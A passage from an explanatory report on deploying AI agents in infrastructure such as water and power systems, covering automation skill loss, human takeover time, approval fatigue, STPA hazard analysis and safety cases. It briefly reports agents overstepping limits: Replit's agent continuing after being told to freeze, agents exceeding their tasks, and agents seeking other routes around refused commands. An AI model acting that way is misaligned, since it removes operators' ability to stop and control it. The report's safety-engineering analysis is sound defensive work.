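The AWS outage partly supports Hochstein. An automatic failover was removing healthy capacity, and engineers stopped it nearly three hours after their monitoring had detected the trouble. The failover followed fixed rules that the engineers could look up, and they could switch it off. An agent might have done more harm. AWS's systems were reporting "insufficient capacity", and the remedy was to send them less work. At Anthropic, Claude repeatedly saw a jump in requests and mistakenly asked for more servers, which would have been the opposite of what AWS needed.

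Agents could resolve most incidents faster and still do more harm than good. Suppose they handle 1,000 incidents a year, save half an hour on each of 990 and prolong the other ten. They save 495 hours, so they reduce total incident time as long as the ten bad cases last less than about 50 extra hours on average. But an hour without a city's power does far more harm than an hour without one internal tool, so a single severe case could outweigh all the time saved.

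To settle the question, operators would therefore need records showing whether each repair attempt helped or did harm, when the agent called a person, and how long people then needed. They would have to compare these with records of similar incidents that people handled from the start. Since the worst cases are rare, they would also need to create complex faults in a realistic test system and hand them to engineers partway through. If agents usually stopped in time and left the system no harder to repair, Tane would have the better case for that kind of system. Tane's proposed two-week trial, in which an agent with read access diagnoses a company's noisiest alert, is a sensible test of diagnosis but can't reveal a harmful repair.

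Until such records exist, the evidence favours agents that investigate first and need approval for most repairs. If an operator allows automatic repairs, it can limit the number of attempts and give staff a single switch that freezes every agent's write access.

### A few providers, and a loop

Many operators rent their models and computing from the same companies. Pendleton and colleagues warned in 2024 that essential systems were concentrated in a few large cloud companies, and they say several outages have since confirmed their concern. They also see AI investment concentrating in a handful of companies.

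Concentration can still make each operator's service more reliable. If 100 water utilities run agents on their own servers, and each utility's servers fail for 10 hours a year at random times, the failures total 1,000 utility-hours. But rarely are more than one or two utilities down at once, and neighbours can lend them staff. If all 100 use one provider that fails for 2 hours a year, the total falls to 200 utility-hours, but they all fail at the same time and have no staff to lend each other.

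A contract with a second model provider helps only if the two providers don't share a cloud region or a network such as Cloudflare's, whose outage in November 2025 affected both OpenAI and Anthropic. Even if they share neither, thousands of customers could switch to the second provider in the same minute and overload it, turning a common-cause failure into a cascade. An operator can ask for reserved capacity and test whether a small model on its own site could handle the most urgent tasks.

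A blackout can cut a grid operator off from its cloud agent, and losing the agent can then prolong the blackout. Suppose the operator relies on the agent to plan how to restore supply. The telecom equipment between the data centre and the control room may have batteries that last only a few hours. Once they run down, the operator loses the agent and restores power more slowly, which keeps the telecom equipment down for longer. AWS had a smaller version of this problem in October 2025, when engineers had to restore key internal tools before they could continue the recovery.

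Grid engineers already plan for a black start, in which a few power stations start up without outside electricity and then supply the others. Everything needed for those first steps, including software and communications, has to work while the rest of the grid is down. A cloud agent can help prepare the plan, but the control room needs a copy that staff can follow without the agent.

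## Whether people can take over when the agent fails

A paper copy of the black-start plan is useful only if the control room staff can still carry it out. By the time they need it, the agent may have been doing the job for years, and some of the staff may never have done it themselves.

### Bainbridge's argument

The classic account of this problem is decades older than AI agents. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper about process plants and aircraft, argues that automation can make the operator's job harder. Lisanne Bainbridge was a psychologist at University College London, and the argument has four steps:

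1. Designers consider people unreliable, so they automate as much of the work as they can.
2. They leave the operator whatever they couldn't automate, which is mostly the rare and difficult cases.
3. The operator no longer does the routine work, and so loses the practice that the difficult cases require.
4. When the automation fails, something is usually wrong with the process too, so the operator needs more skill than usual, not less.

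An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few small adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to make repeated corrections. An expert who has only watched screens for years can lose this skill, and may then be unable to tell a fault in the plant from the effects of their own clumsy adjustments.

Classroom teaching doesn't solve this, because people forget knowledge they never use. Bainbridge noted a concern that automated plants of the time relied on staff who had learned to run them by hand, and that the next generation wouldn't have those skills. The invented water utility lost such skills when its last planner retired.

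Watching the automation is poor practice for taking over, too. Even highly motivated people can't pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a screen where little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because staff rarely have to intervene. This spending is hard to justify to a manager who sees an agent with an excellent record and training that seems unnecessary. Agents may also make the problem worse than it was in 1983, because they can take over diagnosis and scheduling, which used to keep operators thinking about the process. CISA lists the loss of manual operating skills among the risks of AI in OT, and adds that staff who rely on AI may miss safety information when the AI misses it.

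### The time a takeover needs

To take over, people have to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do and then do it. They succeed only if

time to notice + understand + decide + act < time until harm.

The withdrawal test starts when the agent stops. This sum starts when the agent goes wrong, which can be much earlier.

Suppose an agent wrongly closes the inlet of a reservoir. The reservoir holds 48 million litres above the safe minimum, and the town uses 2 million litres an hour, so staff have 24 hours to respond. They take two hours to notice, one to find the cause, half an hour to decide what to do, and an hour and a half to drive out and open the valve, for a total of five hours. Even someone who has to look up the procedure will probably reopen the valve in time.

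A power grid can leave almost no time. When supply falls below demand, the spinning generators slow down and the grid's frequency drops. Suppose that a 60-hertz grid suddenly loses 5% of its supply, and that the rotation of its generators stores enough energy to meet full demand for 4 seconds. The frequency starts to fall at

0.05 × 60 / (2 × 4) = 0.375 hertz per second.

Many North American grids begin disconnecting customers automatically at about 59.5 hertz. If nothing else responded, the frequency would fall to that level in 1.3 seconds. In practice, automatic controls at other power stations raise output, which slows the fall. No person, however well trained, could react fast enough to do this, so the fallback for an agent that works at this speed has to be simpler automation. People can take over slower decisions, such as which power stations should run in the next hour.

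Bainbridge thought that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that engineers shouldn't build the process if they can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. A person can shut a process down by hand if the shutdown can safely wait several minutes. For failures in between, well-rehearsed responses can give staff more time, but staff need frequent practice on a realistic simulator.

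Understanding what the process is doing is often the slowest part of taking over. Bainbridge observed that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator whom the agent calls at 3 a.m. doesn't get that time. The agent should therefore ask for help early, and fixed automation should hold the process steady for at least half an hour wherever it can.

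Air France Flight 447 shows how a takeover can fail after people have noticed the problem. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's airspeed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots knew at once that they had control, but they never recognised that the aircraft had stalled, meaning its wings had lost lift. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators found that the co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings.

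### Evidence on lost skill

The best-known measurement of skill loss from AI comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using an AI tool to spot bowel growths in late 2021. Doctors there still performed some colonoscopies without the tool, so the researchers could compare unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before the centres introduced it with those from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

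Before the introduction, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, the figure was 145 of 648 (22.4%), according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

Critics doubt that AI caused all of it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London notes that the total number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also questions whether people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may only have changed their habits. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study didn't report how long doctors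 spent withdrawing the scope, which can strongly affect how many growths they find.

A later Norwegian trial found no loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table gives the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

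| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors' apparent gain after the removal disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor performed each examination. Three of those seven doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so their results are uncertain. For the experienced group, the margin of error includes a modest decline, but not one as large as the Polish estimate.

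The evidence that experts lose skill within months is therefore mixed. Neither study tested the situation that worried Bainbridge most, because the doctors kept performing colonoscopies throughout. Staff at a utility might go years without planning a day's pumping.

### How many plants could run by hand

SANS asked 696 industrial security practitioners whether their critical processes could sustain safe production in manual mode, without central control systems, for more than 48 hours. Only 15% said they were fully capable, 34% said partially, and 40% didn't know, according to *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026). In *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published in November 2026, the OT Cyber Coalition argues that US policy on AI security should make resilience a central aim. The report cites the 15% figure, according to The IT Nerd (2026) in *New report urges stronger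 OT security*.

The survey question was about losing central control, which is much worse than losing an agent, because a plant without its agent would normally still have its SCADA screens. The figure is more relevant to a blackout or an attack that disables both the agent and the screens. It also rests on the respondents' own judgement, and Hinton (2026) reports in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* that seven vendors, several of which sell monitoring tools, sponsored the survey.

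The 40% who didn't know may be the more worrying group, since they would have found out from a realistic drill. Only 29% of organisations test their resilience plans at least once a year, and 16% have never formally tested them.

Senior executives were more confident in a separate, smaller survey about a full compromise of office IT. All respondents expected production to continue, and 62% expected to rely on manual controls for a time. They said their incident exercises required IT security staff to attend in 83% of cases, but plant managers and frontline operators, who would have to run the plant by hand, in only 58%.

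### Why approving every action can be a weak safeguard

An operator might try to avoid takeovers by having a person approve everything the agent does. But Bainbridge argued that if a company uses a computer because human judgement isn't good enough for the task, the person checking it has no sound basis for rejecting the computer's decisions.

Habit further weakens human review. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But in an Anthropic test reported by the website Hyrax, people blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

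Anthropic had an interest in these results because it used them to justify making the automated check its default. Test participants may also be less careful than engineers guarding their own plant. Still, a reviewer who catches 5% of dangerous commands lets 19 out of 20 through. But users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that people read one large proposal more carefully than a stream of small ones.

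People can also follow bad advice when they have time to think. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 doctors worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT if they wished. The advice given to one group contained deliberate, serious errors, and that group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, even though all the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI.

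Some approval requests are impossible to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the actions went through on automatic approval, and in 31 the request showed a command but not its effect. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

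### What makes approval meaningful

A reviewer can read an agent's requests properly only if there are few enough of them. If a proper check takes ten minutes, a reviewer who does nothing else can complete 48 in an eight-hour shift. If the agent sends 240, the reviewer has two minutes for each. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) recommends letting low-risk actions proceed automatically, requiring approval for risky ones and banning some outright.

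When nobody has a legitimate need for an action, banning it works better than asking the user to approve it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants wrote 140 rules for an agent. Only 26 of the rules settled a decision in advance, and the rest required the agent to ask the participant. The agent carried out 148 actions that went beyond its task, 133 of which participants had personally approved. A flat ban on actions involving private data would have stopped all the overreach in that category without blocking anything the task required.

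The reviewer also needs information that doesn't come only from the agent. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) found that showing reviewers evidence of the agent's earlier actions accounted for most of the fall in unsafe approvals. Adding a summary of the likely consequence seemed to help further, though this was less certain. A confident but wrong summary could mislead people. At a waterworks, a request to stop a pump should therefore come with the tank level from a separate gauge.

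Reviewers need time as much as they need information. A reviewer who is already handling an alarm can't work out what state the plant is in within two minutes, so the agent should send planned changes well in advance.

Finally, the reviewer needs real authority to refuse. Allan Tucker of Brunel University told the Science Media Centre that people may find it less risky to agree with an AI than to defend overruling it. Pressure to deliver also encourages approval, and *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approvals may reflect this pressure or fatigue rather than trust. Managers can help by treating mistaken refusals as a normal part of the job. An agent refused permission to run a command may look for another way to get the same result, so the system should block the result as well as the command.

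An operator can measure this by occasionally sending reviewers a harmful request that the system would never carry out. Bainbridge warned that staff stop trusting a computer if someone artificially raises its failure rate, so reviewers should know that such tests happen and learn the result right after each one. Refusing good requests should lower a reviewer's score, since rejecting everything would otherwise earn full marks.

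### When people are the weaker part

People cause many failures. Someone put the fluoride pump in Sandy into manual mode, and a MISO analyst went to lunch without restarting the tool that might have revealed the danger in Ohio. If an agent makes fewer such mistakes, requiring human control can do more harm than good.

Automation has also helped make some industries safer. Airliners carry systems that warn pilots when they are flying towards the ground, and working aircraft now rarely crash into hillsides. Better engines, training and air traffic control have made flying safer too.

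The colonoscopy research shows how a tool can be worth using even if it erodes skill. Across 44 randomised trials that Zhou cites, doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without, a gain of 8 percentage points. Taking the Polish drop of 6 points at face value, the tool would improve detection on average as long as it was available for more than

6 / (6 + 8) ≈ 43% of examinations.

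This is only a rough guide, because the figures come from different patients and doctors. Conditions are also less favourable in infrastructure, because a storm could disable a grid operator's agent just when mistakes would do the most damage.

Counting human errors also leaves out the failures that people prevent. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that people's ability to vary what they do is an indispensable asset, although engineers tend to treat it as a problem. An outage log records the engineer who typed the wrong command, but usually not the one who noticed an odd noise and prevented a failure. An operator comparing an agent with its staff has to count both the errors and the prevented failures.

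### Keeping a fallback usable

The most direct remedy is practice with the agent switched off. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand briefly in each shift, or using a simulator if that isn't practical. The water utility could have staff plan one district's pumping every week and the whole network's once a quarter. Manual operation has its own risks, so beginners should start on the simulator, and the agent's limits should stay in force during live drills.

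Drills should also include surprises. Trainers can't simulate a fault that nobody has imagined, and written procedures can't cover every case, so staff need to practise general ways of investigating a problem. Some drills should take place at night, with the phones or the office network down.

Exercises have to include the people who would do the work. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025) reports that organisations that considered themselves fully prepared were 66% more likely to include field technicians in their exercises, although good management may explain both. In the 2026 survey, 46% of organisations that tested every year and had built control systems into their recovery plans expected to restore their most critical facility within a day, compared with 27% overall. These are forecasts, and Hinton cites a separate finding that real recoveries take about twice as long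 as planned, so drills should measure how long recovery takes.

A staffing floor sets the minimum number of people who can do the job by hand. Covering one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week. If employees work 40 hours and spend a fifth of that on leave, illness and training, the post needs

168 / 32 = 5.25 people,

and two posts need 11. If two people run each monthly drill, those 11 share 24 places a year and practise about twice each. A larger team is less vulnerable to a resignation, but needs more drills to stay competent. Many sites have little to spare: 68% of respondents to the SANS survey said that losing one or two key people would delay their response or put operations at severe risk.

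Staff also need equipment that works without the agent. Bainbridge endorsed connecting displays of the most important measurements directly to the instruments and leaving the finer detail to software. The utility should keep local pump controls, spare parts and an up-to-date planning spreadsheet, and use them in drills, because a control panel left unused for five years may not work.

Staff also need to be able to stop the agent without its cooperation. Jason Lemkin told Replit's agent in a chat to freeze, and it carried on. A stop switch should cut the agent's write access at the point where its commands reach the equipment. It should also cancel waiting commands and apply to any other agents or scripts that act on the agent's behalf.

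Stopping the agent's commands may not make the plant safe. A PLC would keep a pump at the agent's last set point, which could overfill a tank. The switch should therefore also load safe settings or hand control to the older automation, as Google's cooling system did. Anyone on shift should be allowed to use the switch without calling a manager. Staff should test it with the company's login service down, since a switch that requires them to sign in could fail in the same outage as the agent.

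## How hazards are identified and argued before deployment

Most operators don't have the resources to apply every safeguard to every agent, so before giving an agent write access, they need to work out how it could do harm and which safeguards would prevent that. They then have to convince someone outside the project team that those safeguards are enough.

An assessor can begin by asking what people could lose if the agent goes wrong, which of its actions could cause that loss, what would stop those actions, and whether a simpler tool would do the job.

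An operator should decide early whether a simpler tool would work, because not deploying an agent avoids all of the agent's hazards. Pump scheduling is mostly arithmetic, and Dutch utilities have long used forecasting software for similar work. A language model might still help the invented water utility by extracting facts for a person to check, such as a closed valve mentioned in a contractor's email. The utility could leave the schedule to conventional software. Suppose it considers this and still wants an agent to run a pump.

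Reid and colleagues use three phases from the risk-management standard ISO 31000: identifying what could happen, analyzing what is measurable about its likelihood and impact, and evaluating whether the risk is acceptable. A list of possible failures completes only the first phase. Evaluation depends on the site, so a vendor can't do it for the utility.

### Methods that look for broken parts

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which the US military introduced in the late 1940s, starts with the parts of a system. For each part, engineers write down how it could fail, what would happen next and how anyone would notice. One line for the utility's tank gauge might read: "sticks at its last value; pump starts too late; reading stays flat for an hour".

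A fault tree, a method from Bell Labs in the early 1960s, works backwards from an accident such as "the tank runs dry". Engineers write the possible causes underneath, joined by OR if any one is enough and by AND if all have to happen. Suppose that the main pump breaks down once in ten years and that the standby pump fails to start one time in twenty. If the two are independent, both fail

0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 times a year,

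or about once in 200 years.

Both methods suit equipment whose parts fail in known ways at known rates, although engineers can be badly wrong about the rates. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes an aircraft battery whose maker calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

These methods have more trouble with accidents in which nothing breaks. NASA's Mars Polar Lander was probably lost this way in 1999. Its software was meant to shut down the descent engines when sensors on the legs detected touchdown. The legs also produced a brief false signal as they unfolded, which the software requirements didn't mention. The software treated this signal as a landing and stopped the engines about 40 metres above the surface. Thomas (2024) points out in *STPA Introduction* that every component performed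 exactly as designed.

The pump agent could cause a similar accident. Electricity is expensive on a hot day, so the agent leaves the pump off and plans to refill the tank overnight. A repair crew closes a valve that evening and records it in a system that the agent doesn't read. By morning the tank is empty. The gauge, the pump and the PLC all worked, and the agent followed its instructions. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) argues that, with AI in general, a loss can occur even when every component in the control loop operates properly.

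If an analyst added a box labelled "agent chooses a bad schedule" to a fault tree, the box would need a probability that nobody knows, and it wouldn't show which circumstances make a schedule bad. Feedback loops and behaviour that matches the specification also matter a great deal for an agent, and Thomas adds that models based on chains of failures leave both out.

### STPA

Nancy Leveson of MIT developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats an accident as a failure of control rather than of a component. Thomas lists four things any controller needs: a suitable goal, the power to act, a way to observe the process and a correct model of it. The pump agent had the first two on that Friday, but it couldn't observe the valve, so its model of the network was wrong.

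Leveson and Thomas report that, in comparisons, STPA found every cause that older methods found and many more, in less time and for less money. They developed and teach the method, and some of these comparisons were presented at MIT's own workshops. The claim is plausible for software-heavy systems, but independent comparisons would be stronger evidence. Researchers have only recently begun to apply STPA to the most advanced AI systems, according to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026).

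### A worked example: the pump agent

The utility first lists the losses it wants to prevent:

- L-1: people fall ill or suffer injuries
- L-2: customers lose their water supply
- L-3: pumps or pipes suffer damage

It then lists hazards, which in STPA are states of the system that would lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. A heatwave doesn't count, because the utility can't control it. A stuck gauge doesn't count either, because it is a cause of a hazard. Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about seven to ten hazards, and three are enough to begin:

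- H-1: the tank holds less than its emergency reserve [L-1, L-2]
- H-2: the pressure in the mains leaves its safe range [L-1, L-2, L-3]
- H-3: the pump runs without enough water or against a closed valve [L-3]

The codes in brackets show which losses each hazard can cause. Low pressure, for example, can make people ill by letting dirty water seep into leaking pipes, and high pressure can burst pipes.

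Engineers turn each hazard into a constraint by inverting it. H-1 becomes "the tank must hold at least its emergency reserve". They also add a constraint for when prevention fails, which says that if the level drops below the reserve, the utility must detect the drop and restore the level.

The second step is a control diagram. Commands go down the left side and information comes back up the right.

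```
Control-room operator
   |  approve, override,           ^  schedule, alarms,
   v  switch off                   |  calls for help
Pump agent
   |  run pump                     ^  level, pressure, flow,
   v                               |  demand forecast
PLC with fixed limits
   |  motor on or off              ^  sensor readings
   v                               |
Pump, mains and tank
```

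The operator can also send commands straight to the PLC. The diagram already shows one problem, since nothing tells the agent about closed valves.

In the third step of STPA, analysts identify how each command could be unsafe. There are four ways: the controller doesn't give the command, gives it when it shouldn't, gives it at the wrong time, or continues it for too long or too briefly. The table covers two of the agent's commands.

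| Kind of unsafe action | Run the pump | Call the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent doesn't run the pump when the tank is near its reserve and demand is rising [H-1] | The agent doesn't call when the level gauge and the flow meter disagree [H-1, H-2] |
| Wrongly given | The agent runs the pump while a valve downstream is closed [H-2, H-3] | The agent calls about a routine matter while the operator is dealing with a burst main [H-1, H-2] |
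| Mistimed | The agent starts the pump after the evening peak has drained the tank [H-1] | The agent calls when too little water is left for anyone to respond in time [H-1] |
| Wrong duration | The agent stops the pump before the tank holds enough for the night [H-1], or keeps it running after the intake runs low [H-3] | Not applicable, because a call either happens or doesn't |

Every entry needs to state the circumstances that make the action dangerous. "The agent runs the pump" is incomplete, because the utility normally wants the pump to run and the action is dangerous only when the valve is closed. The entry also has to describe the real state of the plant rather than the state shown in the agent's data. A mismatch between the two is a cause, which belongs in the fourth step.

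Leveson and Thomas advise engineers to include an action in the analysis even if an interlock would block it. STPA is a worst-case analysis, so it allows for the possibility that the interlock may not work, and the utility would want to prevent the bad command even if the interlock worked.

Filling in the table can also reveal a missing hazard. An engineer might notice that the agent could leave the pump off for three days in cool weather, when a full tank lasts that long. None of the three hazards covers this, but the chlorine in standing water gradually decays. The team adds H-4: water stays in the tank longer than its disinfectant lasts [L-1]. Nobody had written down a rule about refreshing the water because the old planners did it out of habit.

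The operator's commands need to be examined in the same way. For example, an operator who thinks the agent is only giving advice might not switch it off when it misbehaves. Xiao and colleagues cite studies in which digital control rooms reduced reported human-error incidents from 49% to 41%. But the new screens also brought new errors, including this kind of confusion about which mode a system is in.

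### From causes to constraints

In the fourth step, analysts identify why each unsafe action might happen and why a correct command might have no effect. The table covers one hazardous situation, in which the pump stays off although the tank is near its reserve and demand is rising.

| Where the cause lies | Example | Resulting constraint |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stops working | The model's provider has an outage | The PLC must return to fixed level control if it receives no valid command for ten minutes |
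| The agent's choice of action | An instruction to save electricity outweighs the low level | The PLC must run the pump below a set level, whatever the agent commands |
| Another controller | A maintenance program wrongly lists the pump as out of service | Staff must confirm any entry that takes a pump out of service |
| The agent's information | The gauge sticks, and the agent keeps using the afternoon's reading | A separate device must sound an alarm when two gauges disagree |
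| The path from command to pump | Someone has left the pump in manual mode | SCADA must compare the measured flow with the command and alert the operator to a mismatch |

For each cause, the team should also ask whether an attacker could produce it on purpose. Analysts often find this step the hardest to organise. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) gives it a more formal structure, partly so that reviewers can spot gaps.

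Nearly all of these constraints apply to something other than the agent. With ordinary software, programmers would be required to implement "run the pump when the tank is near its reserve". A language model has no line of code for them to change, and it may not follow a written instruction. Controllers that learn by trial and error pose a related difficulty. According to *RL-STPA* (2026), the steps of STPA map clearly onto engineered components but need reinterpreting for trained ones.

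*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) recommends giving each constraint at least one controller, such as an automated safeguard or a human supervisor, and then repeating the analysis on the new design. In this example, the repeated analysis would show that the rule requiring the PLC to run the pump when the level is low could also make it run the pump against a valve that a repair crew has closed (H-3). The utility therefore also needs a pressure trip or a way for the crew to lock the pump off.

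The team also has to redo the hazard analysis when the agent changes. One constraint in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* is that safeguards must match or exceed an AI model's actual capabilities and autonomy at all times. An analysis of an agent that runs one pump won't cover the same agent once it runs twenty.

STPA takes effort to learn and apply. Thomas says proper training takes about 40 hours of practice. A real network with dozens of commands could produce hundreds of entries, and the basic method doesn't rank them or estimate how likely they are, although a 2023 guide from VTT, a Finnish research centre, adds a way to prioritise them. For parts that fail at known rates, the utility can still use fault trees.

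### How reliable a safeguard has to be

STPA shows that the pump needs a pressure trip but not how reliable the trip must be. Engineers specify that reliability using the safety integrity levels (SILs) of IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems. A SIL applies to an individual safety function, such as "stop the pump when the pressure passes the limit", not to a whole plant.

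| Level | Chance of failing when needed, for functions that act once a year or less | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions that act more often or continuously |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ |

The right-hand column begins at 10⁻⁵ per hour, the best rate that Britain's safety regulator lets a designer claim for an ordinary control system.

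Suppose that the utility will accept a main bursting from excess pressure once in 1,000 years. Without the trip, the agent and the ordinary controls would let the pressure rise too far once in five years. The trip may then fail in at most

(1/1,000) / (1/5) = 0.005

of the cases where the utility needs it, or one in 200. That calls for SIL 2.

These bands work best for hardware, whose random failures engineers can estimate from experience. Software doesn't wear out, so IEC 61508 also requires stricter development methods at each higher level. For example, programmers might have to trace every requirement to the code that fulfils it. Nobody can do that with a trained model, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers that no one wrote individually.

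### What the standards allow for machine learning

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 has very little on AI. It lists artificial intelligence as a technique for correcting faults and marks it "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards, though a developer can still use it with a justification that the assessor accepts. The entry covers only that narrow use and predates modern machine learning.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I can meet the existing functional-safety standards. Class II can't fully meet them, but developers can identify extra methods that compensate. For Class III, no known set of methods is enough. A general-purpose language model probably belongs in Class III if it makes safety decisions, since nobody can yet fully specify its behaviour or check it against a specification.

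The report also distinguishes AI by how closely its role is tied to safety. Some AI makes decisions inside a safety function. Some has no safety function but can still make a safety system act more often. Some is so well separated that it can't affect a safety function.

As a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469 offers guidance but sets no requirements. The committees responsible for it have been working on a specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, that would set requirements. A separate document for carmakers, ISO/PAS 8800, came out in late 2024.

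Many engineers avoid the problem by keeping the model out of the safety function. They add a conventional protective layer, such as a PLC limit or a hardwired trip, which they can assess under the existing rules. The model can output any command, but the layer blocks or replaces those that would break a limit. Aerospace engineers call a version of this approach run-time assurance, and *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) applied STPA to a neural network constrained in this way.

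A protective layer doesn't make the agent's quality irrelevant, though. If a new version of the pump agent let the pressure rise too far ten times a year, a trip that fails one time in 200 would let a main burst about once in

1 / (10 × 0.005) = 20 years,

instead of once in 1,000. The trip would be no worse than before. The utility should therefore count how often its trips act and treat an increase as a reason to demote the agent, even if every trip works.

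The layer also needs a limit that a simple device can measure, and a safe state to move to. Stopping a pump when the pressure is too high meets both conditions. At a bank, a fixed rule can cap the size of an agent's payments, but it can't tell whether a payment below the cap is going to the right person. A grid operator may have no safe state, because cutting off supply is the loss it wants to prevent.

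### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. It consists of a claim, evidence such as test records and analyses, and an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil platforms after a fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. The inquiry's aim was for companies to think through their own hazards instead of just complying with detailed rules.

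The utility's main claim might be that its agent is acceptably safe to run pump 4 at 40 to 60 litres a second for the next six months. It could support this with four smaller claims.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The team has found the important hazards | STPA covered every command that the agent can give | The STPA tables, which the retired planner has reviewed |
| The tank stays above its reserve whatever the agent does | The PLC runs the pump at full flow when the level falls to the reserve | Tests of the PLC with a separate gauge |
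| The pressure stays in its safe range | A trip stops the pump at the upper limit, and an alarm sounds at the lower one | A SIL 2 assessment and regular tests |
| Staff can take over | Planning by hand takes less time than the tank takes to drain | Timed drills, including one at night |

A good reviewer looks for the weakest step, and the claim about the reserve is a strong candidate. The tests show that the PLC starts the pump when the tank reaches its reserve. They don't show that the tank stays above it. During the evening peak, the district uses 80 litres a second, while the pump supplies at most 60. If the level reaches the reserve at the start of a three-hour peak, the tank loses another

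20 litres × 10,800 seconds = 216,000 litres.

The PLC has done exactly what it should, and H-1 happens anyway.

The utility could fix this by having the PLC start the pump while the tank still holds 216,000 litres above the reserve, plus a margin in case a main bursts. The pump would then run more often at expensive times of day, which would reduce the saving from the agent and might mean it is no longer worth having.

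The claim about pressure also has a gap. The trip acts only at the upper limit. At the lower limit, the utility relies on an operator to respond to an alarm, so the reviewer should ask for evidence that someone can respond in time.

### A developer's case and an operator's

OpenAI is working towards safety cases for its own models. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company limits risk at each stage from training to release.

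An OpenAI model now has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news summary of the November document. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI can stop training or withhold the model.

A developer's safety case covers the model across all its users, while an operator's covers one agent at one site. OpenAI can present evidence about how a model behaves in tests and how well the company monitors it, but it can't know that pump 4 at a particular water utility supplies less water than the district uses at its peak. The utility knows this, but it can't inspect the model's training.

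The two cases would also rely on different safeguards. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust a model's training to prevent harm. After release, it relies more on the model's own behaviour, software that blocks dangerous requests, and investigations of misuse. The customer is then responsible for isolating the agent at the site. If an operator simply attached the developer's case to its own, the combined case would not fully cover the agent's connection to the plant.

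The utility can still use parts of the developer's case as evidence, such as known weaknesses and test results for the exact version it runs. It should also ask the developer to report any incident that would change those results.

### Objections to safety cases

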